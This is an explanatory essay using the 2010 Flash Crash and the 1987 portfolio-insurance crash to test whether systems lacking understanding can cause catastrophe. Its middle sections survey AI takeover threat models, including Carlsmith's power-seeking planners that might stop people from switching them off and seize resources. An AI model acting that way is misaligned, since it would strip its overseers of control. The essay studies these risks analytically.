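# Can automated systems that understand nothing cause a catastrophe? Evidence from trading crashes

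## The question and the terms it depends on

Automated trading is the use of computer programs to send buy and sell orders to a financial exchange without a person approving each one. Such programs have taken part in several sudden market crashes. Because exchanges record every order, regulators and economists have reconstructed some of these crashes almost second by second. The crashes are a partial test of some critics' argument that AI cannot be a catastrophic danger because it does not really understand or want anything. The programs involved were often far simpler than any modern AI system, and nobody supposes that they understood what they were doing.

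*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) recounts how a mutual fund company ran a program on 6 May 2010 to sell 75,000 contracts. The program checked how many contracts the whole market had traded in the last minute and aimed to sell 9% of that number in the next. It would aim to sell 900 contracts if the market had traded 10,000, and 4,500 if it had traded 50,000. The rule did not depend on the price, the news, or whether anyone still wanted to buy. Within a quarter of an hour, American share indices had dropped by several per cent.

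Disrupting a national market for an afternoon is far from a catastrophe, so the critics' argument needs testing in two steps. The first is to ask which threat models (step-by-step accounts of how a system could lead to a given harm) need the system to understand something or pursue a goal. The second is to look at what simple automation has done where people connected it directly to markets, aircraft and power grids.

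### Two kinds of understanding, and agency

The statement "It doesn't really understand or want anything" contains at least three claims, and one can be true of a system when the others are false.

Semantic understanding is grasping what symbols mean. The best-known argument that computers lack it is the Chinese room, which the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagines himself in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes against the book and passes back the symbols it prescribes. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running the program cannot be enough to produce understanding.

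Philosophers have been answering Searle ever since. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives most space to the systems reply, which holds that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese, even though the man alone does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, walk out of the room, and still not know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. Supporters of the robot reply concede that there is no understanding in the room, but hold that a computer with cameras and arms could learn what a hamburger is much as a child does. Searle later restated his conclusion as one about consciousness, which the original argument does not directly support, according to the encyclopedia. It therefore seems best to leave open whether semantic understanding involves consciousness.

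For a question about harm, what matters most is something Searle grants at the outset: the answers coming out of the room are correct. Suppose the slips of paper were orders to a stock exchange. The exchange would fill them whatever the man inside grasped or failed to grasp. (Searle did later extend his view to AI risk.)

Functional understanding, by contrast, means having an internal model of the world good enough to predict the results of one's actions and to plan with them. AI researchers often mean something like this by "understanding". *Beyond World Models* (2025) quotes Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who both tie understanding to internal models of how the world works. Ng concedes that there is no agreed scientific test for telling real understanding from apparent understanding, but he thinks language models understand the world to some extent.

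There is some evidence of understanding inside language models, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) sorts into three tiers: concepts, facts about the state of the world, and principles that tie many facts together. Its main example of a concept is an internal pattern in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, in many languages and in pictures. When researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. So the pattern helps to produce talk of the bridge rather than merely accompanying it. Beckmann and Queloz add that such mechanisms exist alongside much cruder ones, including memorisation, so good performance on one task is weak evidence about how a model manages the next. None of this would persuade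 Searle, but it doesn't have to, because a system can have a usable model of the world whether or not its symbols mean anything to it.

Agency is choosing actions in order to reach goals, over several steps and in changing circumstances. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against inferring agency from competence, since fluent output is not evidence of beliefs or desires. But Lin also describes how a system can behave like a decision-maker even though the model at its centre only predicts the next piece of text. Software around the model repeatedly treats some of its output as commands, carries them out, and feeds the results back in as new input. Connecting a model to other software can greatly change what it can do. GeneGPT, a language model with access to online genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark on which models without such tools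 scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

Functional understanding, agency and understanding in Searle's sense don't always occur together. A chess program has an excellent model of a very small world and works towards checkmate over dozens of moves, but on Searle's view it doesn't understand what a queen is. A language model answering a single question may have a good deal of functional understanding and hardly any agency. The 9% selling program had none of the three. One could say it had a goal, to sell 75,000 contracts, but it couldn't choose between ways of reaching it.

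A trading program can carry out its rule without understanding it, an ability the philosopher Daniel Dennett called "competence without comprehension". He credits the idea to both Darwin and Turing in *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, a 2012 essay for the Atlantic. Natural selection builds intricate organisms without understanding what it builds. Turing started with human "computers", the clerks who calculated tables by hand, and broke their work into steps so small that none required knowing what arithmetic is.

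Dennett thinks comprehension comes in degrees. In his view, a processor "sorta" understands addition, a chess program "sorta" understands that its queen is in danger, and enough layers of this eventually count as comprehension. Searle thought no amount of layering would be enough. Their dispute matters a lot for what advanced AI is, but much less for simple automation, because both accept that a mechanism can do a job reliably without grasping what the job is.

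### Why some accidents are "normal"

An accident can happen even when a program does its job. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow made the influential argument that such accidents often come from the way the parts of a system fit together. He described systems along two dimensions.

Interactive complexity is the degree to which a system's parts affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot follow at the time. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, give an example from industrial control. An adaptive controller uses the signals it receives to keep adjusting its model of the plant it runs. During a long calm spell, those signals carry too little information, and the model drifts until the plant starts to oscillate. The oscillation makes the signals informative again, so the controller corrects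 its model and the plant settles down. An operator who doesn't know about this effect sees the plant run well for a long time, shake violently, and recover for no visible reason.

Tight coupling means there is so little slack or delay between parts that a failure in one reaches the others before anyone can step in. The two dimensions are separate, so a row of dominoes can be tightly coupled and still easy to understand. A large university has many odd interactions, but there is usually time to fix a problem in one department before it affects the others.

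Perrow's claim was about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Small failures happen in any large system, and sooner or later some of them will combine in a way nobody foresaw. Complexity keeps operators from understanding what is happening, and tight coupling leaves them too little time to work it out. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent. Williams and Yampolskiy explain that reorganising is no easy cure, because decentralising a system loosens the coupling but adds complexity, and centralising it does the reverse. Calling an accident inevitable without saying when it will happen is a strong claim, and researchers who study organisations with long safety records dispute it.

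Perrow's theory considers only the operators' understanding, not the machine's, so the kind of accident he describes can happen with even the simplest automation.

### Actuators and the scale of harm

A program on its own only turns inputs into outputs. To change anything in the world, it needs an actuator, the part through which its output takes effect, such as a connection that sends orders to an exchange or a motor on an aircraft's tail. If the output goes only to a screen, a person has to act on it and may hesitate or check it first. Williams and Yampolskiy wrote in 2021 that harm from the AI of the time was limited by the power people put directly in its control. The same limit applies to a selling program, but access to an exchange can give it a great deal of power.

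"Harm" covers too wide a range to be useful without a scale. Five levels are enough:

1. Loss to one firm. The owner of the program, or a firm on the other side of its trades, loses money and may go bankrupt.
2. Disruption of a market. Prices stop reflecting what buyers and sellers think an asset is worth, for minutes or days, and many people trade at bad prices.
3. Systemic crisis. Failures spread from one institution to others until lending, payments or some other service that people outside the market rely on stops working properly.
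4. Mass death.
5. Existential catastrophe, which means human extinction, or a permanent loss of civilisation's capacities or of human control over the future.

Catastrophe in the ordinary sense means mass death or the breakdown of systems that a society depends on, so it includes the fourth level and the worst cases of the third. The value "wiped out" in a crash is a poor guide to its level. If a share falls by 10% and recovers within the hour, owners who kept it lose nothing, while those who sold at the bottom lose money to the buyers.

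### How a sale moves a price

More than half of the world's financial markets match buyers with sellers through an electronic limit order book, according to *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015). The book lists offers that nobody has yet accepted. A trader adds to it by placing a limit order, for example to buy 300 shares at $50.00 each. Offers to buy are called bids, offers to sell are called asks, and the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask is the spread. A market order specifies a quantity but no price, and the exchange fills it immediately from the best offers in the book.

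Suppose the lowest ask for a share is $50.01, and someone sends a market order to sell 800 shares into these bids:

| Bid price | Shares wanted | Shares sold | Shares still wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| $49.99 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| $49.95 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| $49.80 | 400 | 200 | 200 |

The seller receives about $49.94 a share on average. The best bid is now $49.80, and the spread has gone from one cent to 21 cents. The price dropped because the order used up the bids, not because of any news about the company. Most orders move the price much less. In an example from *On Simulation of Various Effects in Consolidated Order Book* (2014), a market order for 70 contracts buys 68 at the best price and two at the next price up. But if half the bids in the table had disappeared just before the sale, the seller's order would have used up the bids at all four prices, and the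 remaining 300 shares would have sold at lower bids, however low those were.

Liquidity is how much one can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. Limit orders supply it and market orders use it up. It is easy to confuse with trading volume, and this matters for any program guided by volume. If two traders pass the same 100 shares back and forth ten times, they create a volume of 1,000 shares but no new capacity to absorb a sale. American regulators concluded from the 2010 crash that high volume is not necessarily a reliable sign of liquidity, according to the official summary that MarketWatch reprinted in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

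Much of the liquidity comes from market makers, firms that post both bids and asks and earn the spread between them. A market maker that keeps buying in a falling market accumulates shares that are losing value, so it will buy only so much. Some exchanges require market makers to keep quoting prices. Kirilenko and colleagues point out that the market in which the 2010 program ran had no such requirement.

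High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly. Many of them act as market makers. The term has no precise legal definition, as the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) notes, so researchers have to define it themselves. Kirilenko and colleagues selected accounts whose holdings never grew large and kept returning to their usual level, then classed the ones that traded far more than the rest as high-frequency traders. Claims about what "high-frequency traders" did in a crash depend partly on the definition used.

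A future is a contract whose value depends on the price of something at a set later date. The E-mini, the future that the 2010 program was selling, pays $50 for each point of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. An exchange-traded fund is a basket of assets whose shares trade like a company's. One such fund, SPY, holds the stocks in the S&P 500.

The E-mini and SPY track the same index, and arbitrage keeps their prices together. If heavy selling pushes the future below the fund, an arbitrageur buys the future, sells the fund and keeps the difference. The purchase supports the future's price, and the sale lowers the fund's. On an ordinary day this is useful because it keeps prices consistent. In a crash, the same trades spread the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market, as fast as the programs can make them. In Perrow's terms, arbitrage makes the two markets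 tightly coupled.

### Five questions for every case

We can compare events that seem as different as a stock market crash, an air crash and a blackout by asking the same five questions about each.

1. What did the programs represent? The answer can be a single number, such as last minute's volume, or a detailed model of the world. It settles how much understanding, of the functional kind, the harm required.
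2. What were they connected to? This covers the actuator and also whatever lay beyond it, since an order on one exchange can move prices on another.
3. How fast did the effects spread? What counts is the speed compared with the time people needed to notice, work out what was happening and act.
4. How much harm resulted? The answer is a level on the scale, with money and deaths counted separately.
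5. What stopped it? It may have been a person, or a circuit breaker (a rule that halts trading when prices move too far too fast), or the program may just have run out of things to sell.

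## Which AI threat models require understanding or agency

Searle applied his view of computers to AI risk in "What Your Computer Can't Know" (The New York Review of Books, October 2014), a review of books including *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom considers machines far more intelligent than people and counts human extinction among the possible outcomes. Searle answered that there is no real danger of superintelligent computers killing us all by themselves, because computers have no beliefs, desires or motives.

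### Searle's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Only conscious beings have real beliefs, desires and motives.
2. Computers are not conscious.
3. So computers have no real motives, though people can design them to behave as if they had some.
4. A machine could set out by itself to destroy us only if it had a real motive for doing so.
5. So no computer will set out by itself to destroy us.

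*John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (The Hedgehog Review, 2014) explains the distinction behind this. Mountains and molecules exist whatever anyone thinks of them, but money and marriage exist only because people treat them in a certain way. Searle puts the information in a computer in the same group as money. On his view, Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not literally play chess. It went through a series of electrical states that people interpreted as moves.

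Searle accepts that computers can be dangerous. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, quotes a passage in which he finds it easy to imagine a person programming robots to kill every human they recognise. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he also allowed that a machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. In his review "What Your Computer Can't Know", he asks why suitable behaviour isn't enough and replies that for many purposes it is. Hibbard's *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014) quotes Searle's examples, which include driving cars and flying aircraft, both of which can kill people.

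In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine reconstructs Searle's argument sympathetically. Brains process information and control other systems, such as the feet and the heart, but they also produce consciousness, and with it desire and suffering. Computers already do some of the processing and controlling better than we do, but no computer is conscious, so Levine thinks our best computers are no more likely to rise up than our tables and chairs. The comparison is right that computers have no desires, but it is less helpful for assessing harm, because computers, unlike tables, can control other systems.

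### Whether danger needs a motive

Bostrom had already set this objection aside in *Superintelligence*. MIRI points out that the book leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. In a footnote, Bostrom adds that, contrary to Searle's view, it could have "true intentionality", but that the question is irrelevant to the book's concerns.

In a reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks and others, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said he was worried about "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", where quality means how well the expected results score on an objective that people have specified. He argued that the objective may leave out things people value, and that a sufficiently capable system will tend to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

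Russell argues that if a system controls *n* variables and its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a program divides ten units of water between a farm and a river, with *x* going to the farm and *y* to the river, so that *x* + *y* = 10. If its objective is to make *x* as large as possible, the river gets nothing. This harms the fish because the objective leaves them out, and it requires no hostility toward them. With the objective √*x* + √*y*, the program would give five units to each.

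Whether this answers Searle depends on what "set out by itself" means. If it means acting from a real motive, Searle's argument may well be sound, but it shows only that a computer will never murder us, and a computer could still kill us without a motive. If it means doing something destructive that no person intended, the conclusion would be reassuring, but a program can do that without a motive, as the water program does when it empties the river. Hibbard likewise argues that the danger of AI is in its behaviour, whether or not the system is conscious. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Searle vs Bostrom crucial considerations for EA AI work*, a commenter objects that Searle reaches his general claim by comparing a human mind with a laptop's spell-checker. That comparison can't rule out a computer having "motivation" in the sense Bostrom needs, which is roughly a stable tendency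 to bring about certain outcomes.

A defender of Searle could still claim that a machine without a real mind would never become competent enough to threaten us. MIRI grants that we can't rule this out, because nobody knows what consciousness contributes to human planning. But Searle's Chinese room gives perfect answers without understanding them, so he can't easily argue that a lack of understanding would lead to bad answers.

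I think Russell and Bostrom win this exchange, but what they win is limited.

Trading crashes show that a machine can be dangerous without a motive, but not that anyone will build a system able to pursue an objective against human resistance, or that such a system would have a harmful objective. Those questions are about engineering and what people choose to build, and the philosophy of mind can't settle them.

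### Acting without understanding

The other book in Searle's review was *The 4th Revolution* by Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information then at Oxford. Floridi agrees with Searle that computers can't think, and he finds worries about superintelligence laughable. But his *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* also criticises people who conclude that there is therefore nothing to discuss. He argues that ordinary digital devices do more and more tasks better than we do, "despite being no cleverer than a toaster", largely because we have adapted the world to them with sensors, software and data. In a letter answering Searle in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that the pressing problem is what these surroundings are gradually enabling digital systems to do.

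Floridi views AI as agency without intelligence, though "agency" here means little more than getting things done. He compares it to a dishwasher. A financial exchange fits his description of machine-friendly surroundings very well. Prices arrive as numbers and orders leave as short messages, so a program can trade shares without knowing what a company is. Floridi worries mainly that people will misuse such technologies in ways that harm much of humanity.

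The economist Gary Smith thinks the lack of understanding is itself the danger. He argues that programs are very good at finding statistical patterns but can't judge whether a pattern means anything. For example, if a program tests 1,000 worthless trading rules, and each has a 5% chance of looking successful by luck, about 50 will look successful. A person might notice that a rule makes no sense, but the program will trade on it. The program makes this mistake because it lacks functional understanding, a model of why prices move, not because it lacks consciousness.

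OODA Loop's *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat Yet* (2015) similarly warns that even a mediocre program can do serious harm when people give it enough power. It gives stock-market flash crashes as an example and asks what will happen when imperfect software also drives cars.

Searle, Floridi and Smith all assume that computers understand nothing, which is much harder to take for granted in 2026 than it was a decade ago. AI systems have proved major theorems, and they work as agents on software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People who credit them with understanding can argue that a system can't have memorised a proof nobody had written, and can point to the internal mechanisms that Beckmann and Queloz describe. Sceptics can reply that a system may be brilliant at mathematics but have a poor model of everything else. Searle's own objection doesn't depend on how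 well a system performs.

It is now hard to deny that the best models have functional understanding in at least some fields. Someone who still says that AI understands nothing probably means that it lacks semantic understanding, so it matters a great deal whether any threat model requires semantic understanding.

### What each threat model needs

Strategic takeover is the threat model that requires the most understanding and agency. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. Those models are good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. A system with this last property, which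 Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

The worry is that power would be useful to such a planner for almost any objective. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an example credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine takes over the Earth's resources to build computers that can prove the Riemann hypothesis.

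Takeover requires a lot of functional understanding and agency, but no semantic understanding. Carlsmith counts a system as planning if treating it as a planner gives the right predictions, whether or not it "actually" plans. Thermostats and forest fires don't meet this standard, and neither does the program that sold 9% of the last minute's volume. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, does plan, but its model of the world covers only the board, so it lacks the understanding that takeover requires.

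Carlsmith also argues that harm from such simple systems should be easier to contain. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or to evade the people cleaning it up. Similarly, a system that doesn't seek power can do a lot of damage with the power it already has, but it won't fight to keep that power. Carlsmith therefore finds it hard to see why people would fail to stop it before the harm became existential. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and he raised this to over 10% the following year.

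In misuse, a person supplies the motive. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a risk that comes from a model's competence rather than its failures. Most versions of this threat therefore require functional understanding in a narrow field. A tool that helps to design a toxic molecule must capture something about how structure relates to toxicity, but it doesn't need goals or an understanding of what poison is for. Searle's killer robots are also a case of misuse, so his argument doesn't rule out this threat model.

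Gradual loss of control can happen without a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how people might hand over one decision after another to automated systems that seem more capable or reliable. Each transfer could be reasonable, but together they could weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions and change course. People might keep formal authority after losing any real influence. The systems have to perform well enough, or seem to, for people to rely on them, but they don't have to want authority, because people give it to them.

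Kasirzadeh describes a different slow route, which she calls accumulative risk. Many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Her example is set in 2040, after years of AI-driven manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and unemployment. A cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents, weakened markets collapse, distrust hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. No machine in this scenario has to understand or intend the outcome, but some of them are capable. Propaganda that adapts to each reader requires a working model of readers, and Kasirzadeh gives the networks of hijacked devices some agency of their own.

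Humanity has survived the collapse of earlier civilisations. Kasirzadeh responds to this objection by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19's disruption of economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic showed that disruption can spread around the world quickly, but it doesn't show that a collapse would be permanent, as her hypothesis requires, because societies recovered from most of the disruption. She acknowledges that the hypothesis still needs testing, for example with simulations.

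The remaining threat model is a cascade among interacting systems. Kasirzadeh distinguishes error cascades, in which one system builds on another's mistake, from feedback loops, in which a disturbance returns to where it started and grows with each round. Chin notes that when many agents interact, it may be impossible to trace the harm to any single one. Every program may even work as its designer intended, which is Perrow's point about normal accidents. A cascade needs connected systems whose responses trigger one another, and those systems can be as simple as the 9% rule.

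| Threat model | Semantic understanding | Functional understanding | Agency in the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious revolt, Searle's target | Yes, on his view | Yes | Yes |
| Strategic takeover | No | Yes, including of people and power | Yes |
| Misuse | No | Usually, in a narrow field | No |
| Gradual loss of control | No | Usually, enough for people to rely on it | Not necessarily |
| Accumulative collapse | No | In some of the systems | In some of the systems |
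| Cascade among simple programs | No | No | No |

An AI threat model requires semantic understanding only if it involves a machine that hates us, and none of the arguments for these threat models depends on such a machine.

### From a failure to an existential catastrophe

A threat model can require very little of the machine and still lead only to brief, minor harm. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that catastrophe requires neither consciousness nor hostility, but they argue that a failure must have serious effects in the world, the effects must spread, and attempts to stop them must fail. Even then, a catastrophe becomes existential only if survival or recovery fails too. Each step needs its own evidence. They say that financial collapse, specifically, doesn't imply extinction, since people live in many places, depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and can adapt.

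Sienicki and Sienicki express the last part of the chain as a formula. If *p* is the probability of a given AI-caused catastrophe, and *Q* is the probability of avoiding every permanent outcome once it has happened, the chance of reaching an existential outcome through that catastrophe is *p*(1 − *Q*). With a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 95% chance of avoiding a permanent outcome, the result is 0.5%. These numbers are only an illustration, and Sienicki and Sienicki estimate neither. Gradual loss of control has to be added separately, because it may involve no catastrophe.

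Trading crashes can provide evidence about the early steps, such as how quickly a failure spreads and whether people can interrupt it. They provide very little evidence about *Q*, because no trading crash has made it necessary to rebuild civilisation.

Bostrom is similarly cautious about the 2010 crash. In a box in *Superintelligence*, he calls it a digression because the programs were not particularly intelligent and the threat they posed is "fundamentally different" from the one that concerns him. He still draws three lessons from it. First, simple parts can interact in complicated and unexpected ways. Second, intelligent professionals can give a program an instruction based on a normally sound assumption, such as that high volume means high liquidity, and the program will keep following it after the assumption fails. Third, automation also helped end the crash, since an automatic halt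 stopped trading faster than a person could have.

Bostrom takes the automatic trading halt as a reason to build in safety measures beforehand rather than rely on people to supervise a system as it runs. The halt also suggests that safety does not always depend on understanding, because the circuit breaker understood no more than the selling program did.

### What each position predicts

If Searle is right, the cause of an automated disaster should always trace back to the people who wrote, ordered or connected the program. His argument doesn't limit how large the disaster could be. A simple program could therefore cause a catastrophe consistent with his argument, and that catastrophe would refute the looser claim that only something that wants or understands things can be a catastrophic danger.

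Carlsmith's contrast between passive damage and power-seeking implies that harm from simple programs should stay within the power people gave them, and that switching them off should work. With tight coupling, people could still switch them off too late to prevent serious losses. A simple system would be evidence against Carlsmith if its damage kept growing long after people had understood the problem and tried to stop it.

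Smith and Russell differ over what happens as programs improve. On Smith's account, trouble starts when programs act on meaningless patterns, so a program with a better model of the world should be safer. Russell's argument suggests that a better model can make things worse if the objective is wrong, because the program will pursue it more effectively. Older trading programs are weak evidence for choosing between these predictions, because most of them had hardly any model of the world.

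If disruptions accumulate, as Kasirzadeh hypothesizes, each crash should leave markets somewhat more fragile, so that the next one has wider effects and a slower recovery. But the damage may not accumulate at all if regulators and exchanges repair the weakness that each crash exposes.

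## The October 1987 crash and portfolio insurance

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.6%. On the worst day of the 1929 crash, it fell by 12.8%. Some of the heaviest sellers in 1987 were following portfolio insurance, a trading rule whose basic form fits on one line. Computers did the arithmetic, but people often decided whether to act on the result. We can therefore ask how much of the damage came from the machines and how much from the rule.

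### A rule for selling as prices fall

Portfolio insurance tells a fund to sell stocks as they fall and buy them as they rise, so that the fund never drops below a chosen minimum value, the floor. No insurer pays for losses, because the protection comes entirely from the trading. In the simplest version, the fund holds

stocks = 3 × (value − floor)

and keeps the rest in cash. A fund worth 100 with a floor of 80 holds 60 in stocks and 40 in cash. If stocks fall by 10%, its holding is worth 54 and the whole fund 94. The rule now calls for 3 × (94 − 80) = 42 in stocks, so the fund sells 12. The closer it gets to the floor, the fewer stocks it has left to lose money on.

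This works only if the fund can sell as prices fall. If stocks fell by 40% before it could trade, its 60 in stocks would become 36, and the whole fund would be worth 76, below its floor.

A single fund can easily find buyers for its 12. But suppose so many funds follow the rule that their combined sales push prices down another 5%. Each fund's 42 in stocks becomes 39.9, its target drops to 35.7, and it sells another 4.2. That is a smaller sale than the first, so the selling dies away. If the first sales push prices down by 15% instead, each fund has to sell 12.6, more than the first time. The selling then continues until the funds run low on stocks or new buyers arrive. The formula is the same in both cases, and the only difference is how much selling the available buyers have to absorb.

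The interactions between many investors trading at once are hard to work out on paper. After the crash, the economists Kim and Markowitz simulated them on a computer and found that portfolio insurance could destabilise prices, as Samanidou, Zschischang and colleagues describe in *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets*.

Most insurers in 1987 used more elaborate formulas, which imitated a put option, the right to sell at a fixed price. They usually sold index futures, which were cheaper and quicker to trade than hundreds of separate stocks. Rubinstein, one of the strategy's inventors, wrote in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash* (1988) that every such program needed cheap trading and prices that moved without jumps. The formulas accounted for a client's fund and how the market usually moved, but not for what would happen if everyone using them sold together.

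Some critics saw the danger before the crash. Carlson (2006), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, quotes a Wall Street Journal article of 12 October, a week before the crash, about critics who feared that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks". The strategy's users included large companies. Bookstaber (2017), in *This Is the End*, recalls running programs for Chrysler, Ford and Gillette.

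### 14 to 20 October

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Commission, gives the most detailed account, based on records of individual trades. By October, portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of stocks, after growing more than fourfold during the year. It had helped to push prices up before the crash, because pension funds bought more stocks, believing they could sell quickly.

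On Wednesday 14 October, the government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets expected. The same morning, members of a congressional committee filed a bill to remove tax benefits for corporate takeovers. Interest rates rose, the shares of likely takeover targets collapsed, and portfolio insurers began to sell. They sold futures equivalent to about $530 million of stocks that day, $965 million on Thursday and $2.1 billion on Friday.

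By Friday's close the market was down about 10%. The commission estimated that the insurers' formulas required at least $12 billion of sales by then, a fifth of the stocks they covered, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. One client had followed its adviser's instructions exactly, and over the weekend the adviser told it to sell 70% of its remaining stocks on Monday.

Other traders understood the rule and could see that the insurers had not yet sold as much as it required. They sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices after the insurers had sold.

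On Monday morning, sell orders on the New York Stock Exchange so outnumbered buy orders that many specialists, the dealers responsible for orderly trading in particular stocks, did not open their stocks for the first hour. The published indices still used Friday's prices for those stocks, so futures looked much cheaper relative to stocks than they were. Arbitrageurs placed orders to sell stocks, planning to buy futures later. When the stocks sold for far less than they expected, they rushed to buy futures, setting off an hour-long rally that the portfolio insurers' selling overwhelmed before noon. One portfolio insurance client sold $1.1 billion of stocks in 13 batches.

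Portfolio insurers sold $4 billion in futures that day, over 40% of the volume excluding market makers' trades. On the New York Stock Exchange, three insurers sold just under $2 billion, about a tenth of the total.

Arbitrageurs had been buying futures and selling stocks, which passed the selling from the futures market to the stock market. After about 2 p.m., delays in the exchange's automated order system made them unsure what price they would get, and many stopped trading. Futures lost some of their main buyers and fell far below stocks. This briefly eased the pressure on stocks, but investors took the low futures price as a sign that stocks would fall further, and it made stocks look expensive by comparison. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter, and futures finished the day down 29%.

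On Tuesday both markets opened higher, then futures fell by 27% in just over two hours. At the lowest point, their price implied a Dow of about 1,400, while the index was near 1,700. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures traded, suspended trading at 12:15. This cut off most of the insurers, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the insurers returned, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. Large companies then turned the market around by promising to buy back their own shares.

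### How close the financial system came to failing

The greater danger was in the payments behind the trades. A clearing house guarantees each trade, and protects itself by collecting cash, called margin, from members whose positions have lost value. It passes the money to members whose positions have gained. On Monday, members of the futures and options clearing houses had to deposit $3 billion. According to Carlson, the futures clearing house demanded about ten times as much margin as usual.

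The clearing houses collected from losers well before they paid winners, and they did not offset a firm's gains in one market against its losses in another. A firm that had lost $100 million on options and gained $100 million on futures was no poorer, but it had to pay $100 million at once. Most firms borrowed the money they needed from banks, which were already worried about how much the firms had lost elsewhere. On Tuesday, two firms waited until after 3 p.m. for $1.5 billion that the futures clearing house owed them. A computer fault also disrupted transfers between New York and Chicago banks for about two and a half hours.

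False rumours that the clearing house was insolvent kept some buyers out of the futures market and made banks more reluctant to lend. No clearing house defaulted, though the Brady Commission concluded that the financial system "came close to gridlock". In *The October ’87 Crash Ten Years Later*, Parry (1997) called Tuesday a very serious threat to the entire American financial system. Parry was then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, part of the American central bank. On the five-level scale of harm, the crash was a severe disruption of a market and nearly became a systemic crisis.

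Before trading began on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve announced that it was ready to supply cash and credit to the financial system. It bought securities to put money into the banking system, which pushed the interest rate on overnight loans between banks from over 7.5% to about 7%. Its officials also telephoned the heads of large banks and urged them to keep lending. Carlson cites a report that, after one such call, Citicorp's lending to securities firms rose to $1.4 billion on Tuesday, from a normal level of between $200 million and $400 million.

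Ben Bernanke, who later led the Federal Reserve, argued in 1990 that the banks must have expected to lose money on the loans, since otherwise they would not have needed persuading (quoted in Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*). The banks faced a problem similar to the portfolio insurers'. Cutting credit in a crisis is prudent for one bank, but if every bank does it, the borrowers fail and the banks lose more.

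No recession followed the crash. The American economy boomed in 1988 and 1989, as the Mercatus Center's *Lessons from 'Black Monday'* points out, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago found that stock trading volume in the first half of 1988 was virtually the same as a year earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *The World Economy is still Flying High After the Crash* attributed the strong growth to governments that cut interest rates and expanded the money supply because they feared a recession, so the lack of a recession doesn't show that the crash was harmless in itself.

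### The dispute over the cause

According to the Brady Commission, bad news started the decline, and portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds turned it into a crash by selling regardless of price. *Derivatives and the 1987 market crash* (Baigent and Massaro, 2005) goes further and calls portfolio insurance the only plausible explanation for the sequence and size of the events. American regulators disagreed with each other at the time. The Securities and Exchange Commission thought that strategies using futures had significantly accelerated the fall, while the acting head of the futures regulator told Congress that the trading records did not fit a downward spiral between insurers and arbitrageurs.

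The best evidence against the Brady account comes from other countries. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, compared 23 stock markets and found that 19 fell by more than 20%. The American fall was the fifth smallest in local currency. Asian markets outside Japan began to fall steeply on 19 October, before New York opened. Portfolio insurance was used mainly in the United States, so it does not easily explain why most other markets fell further.

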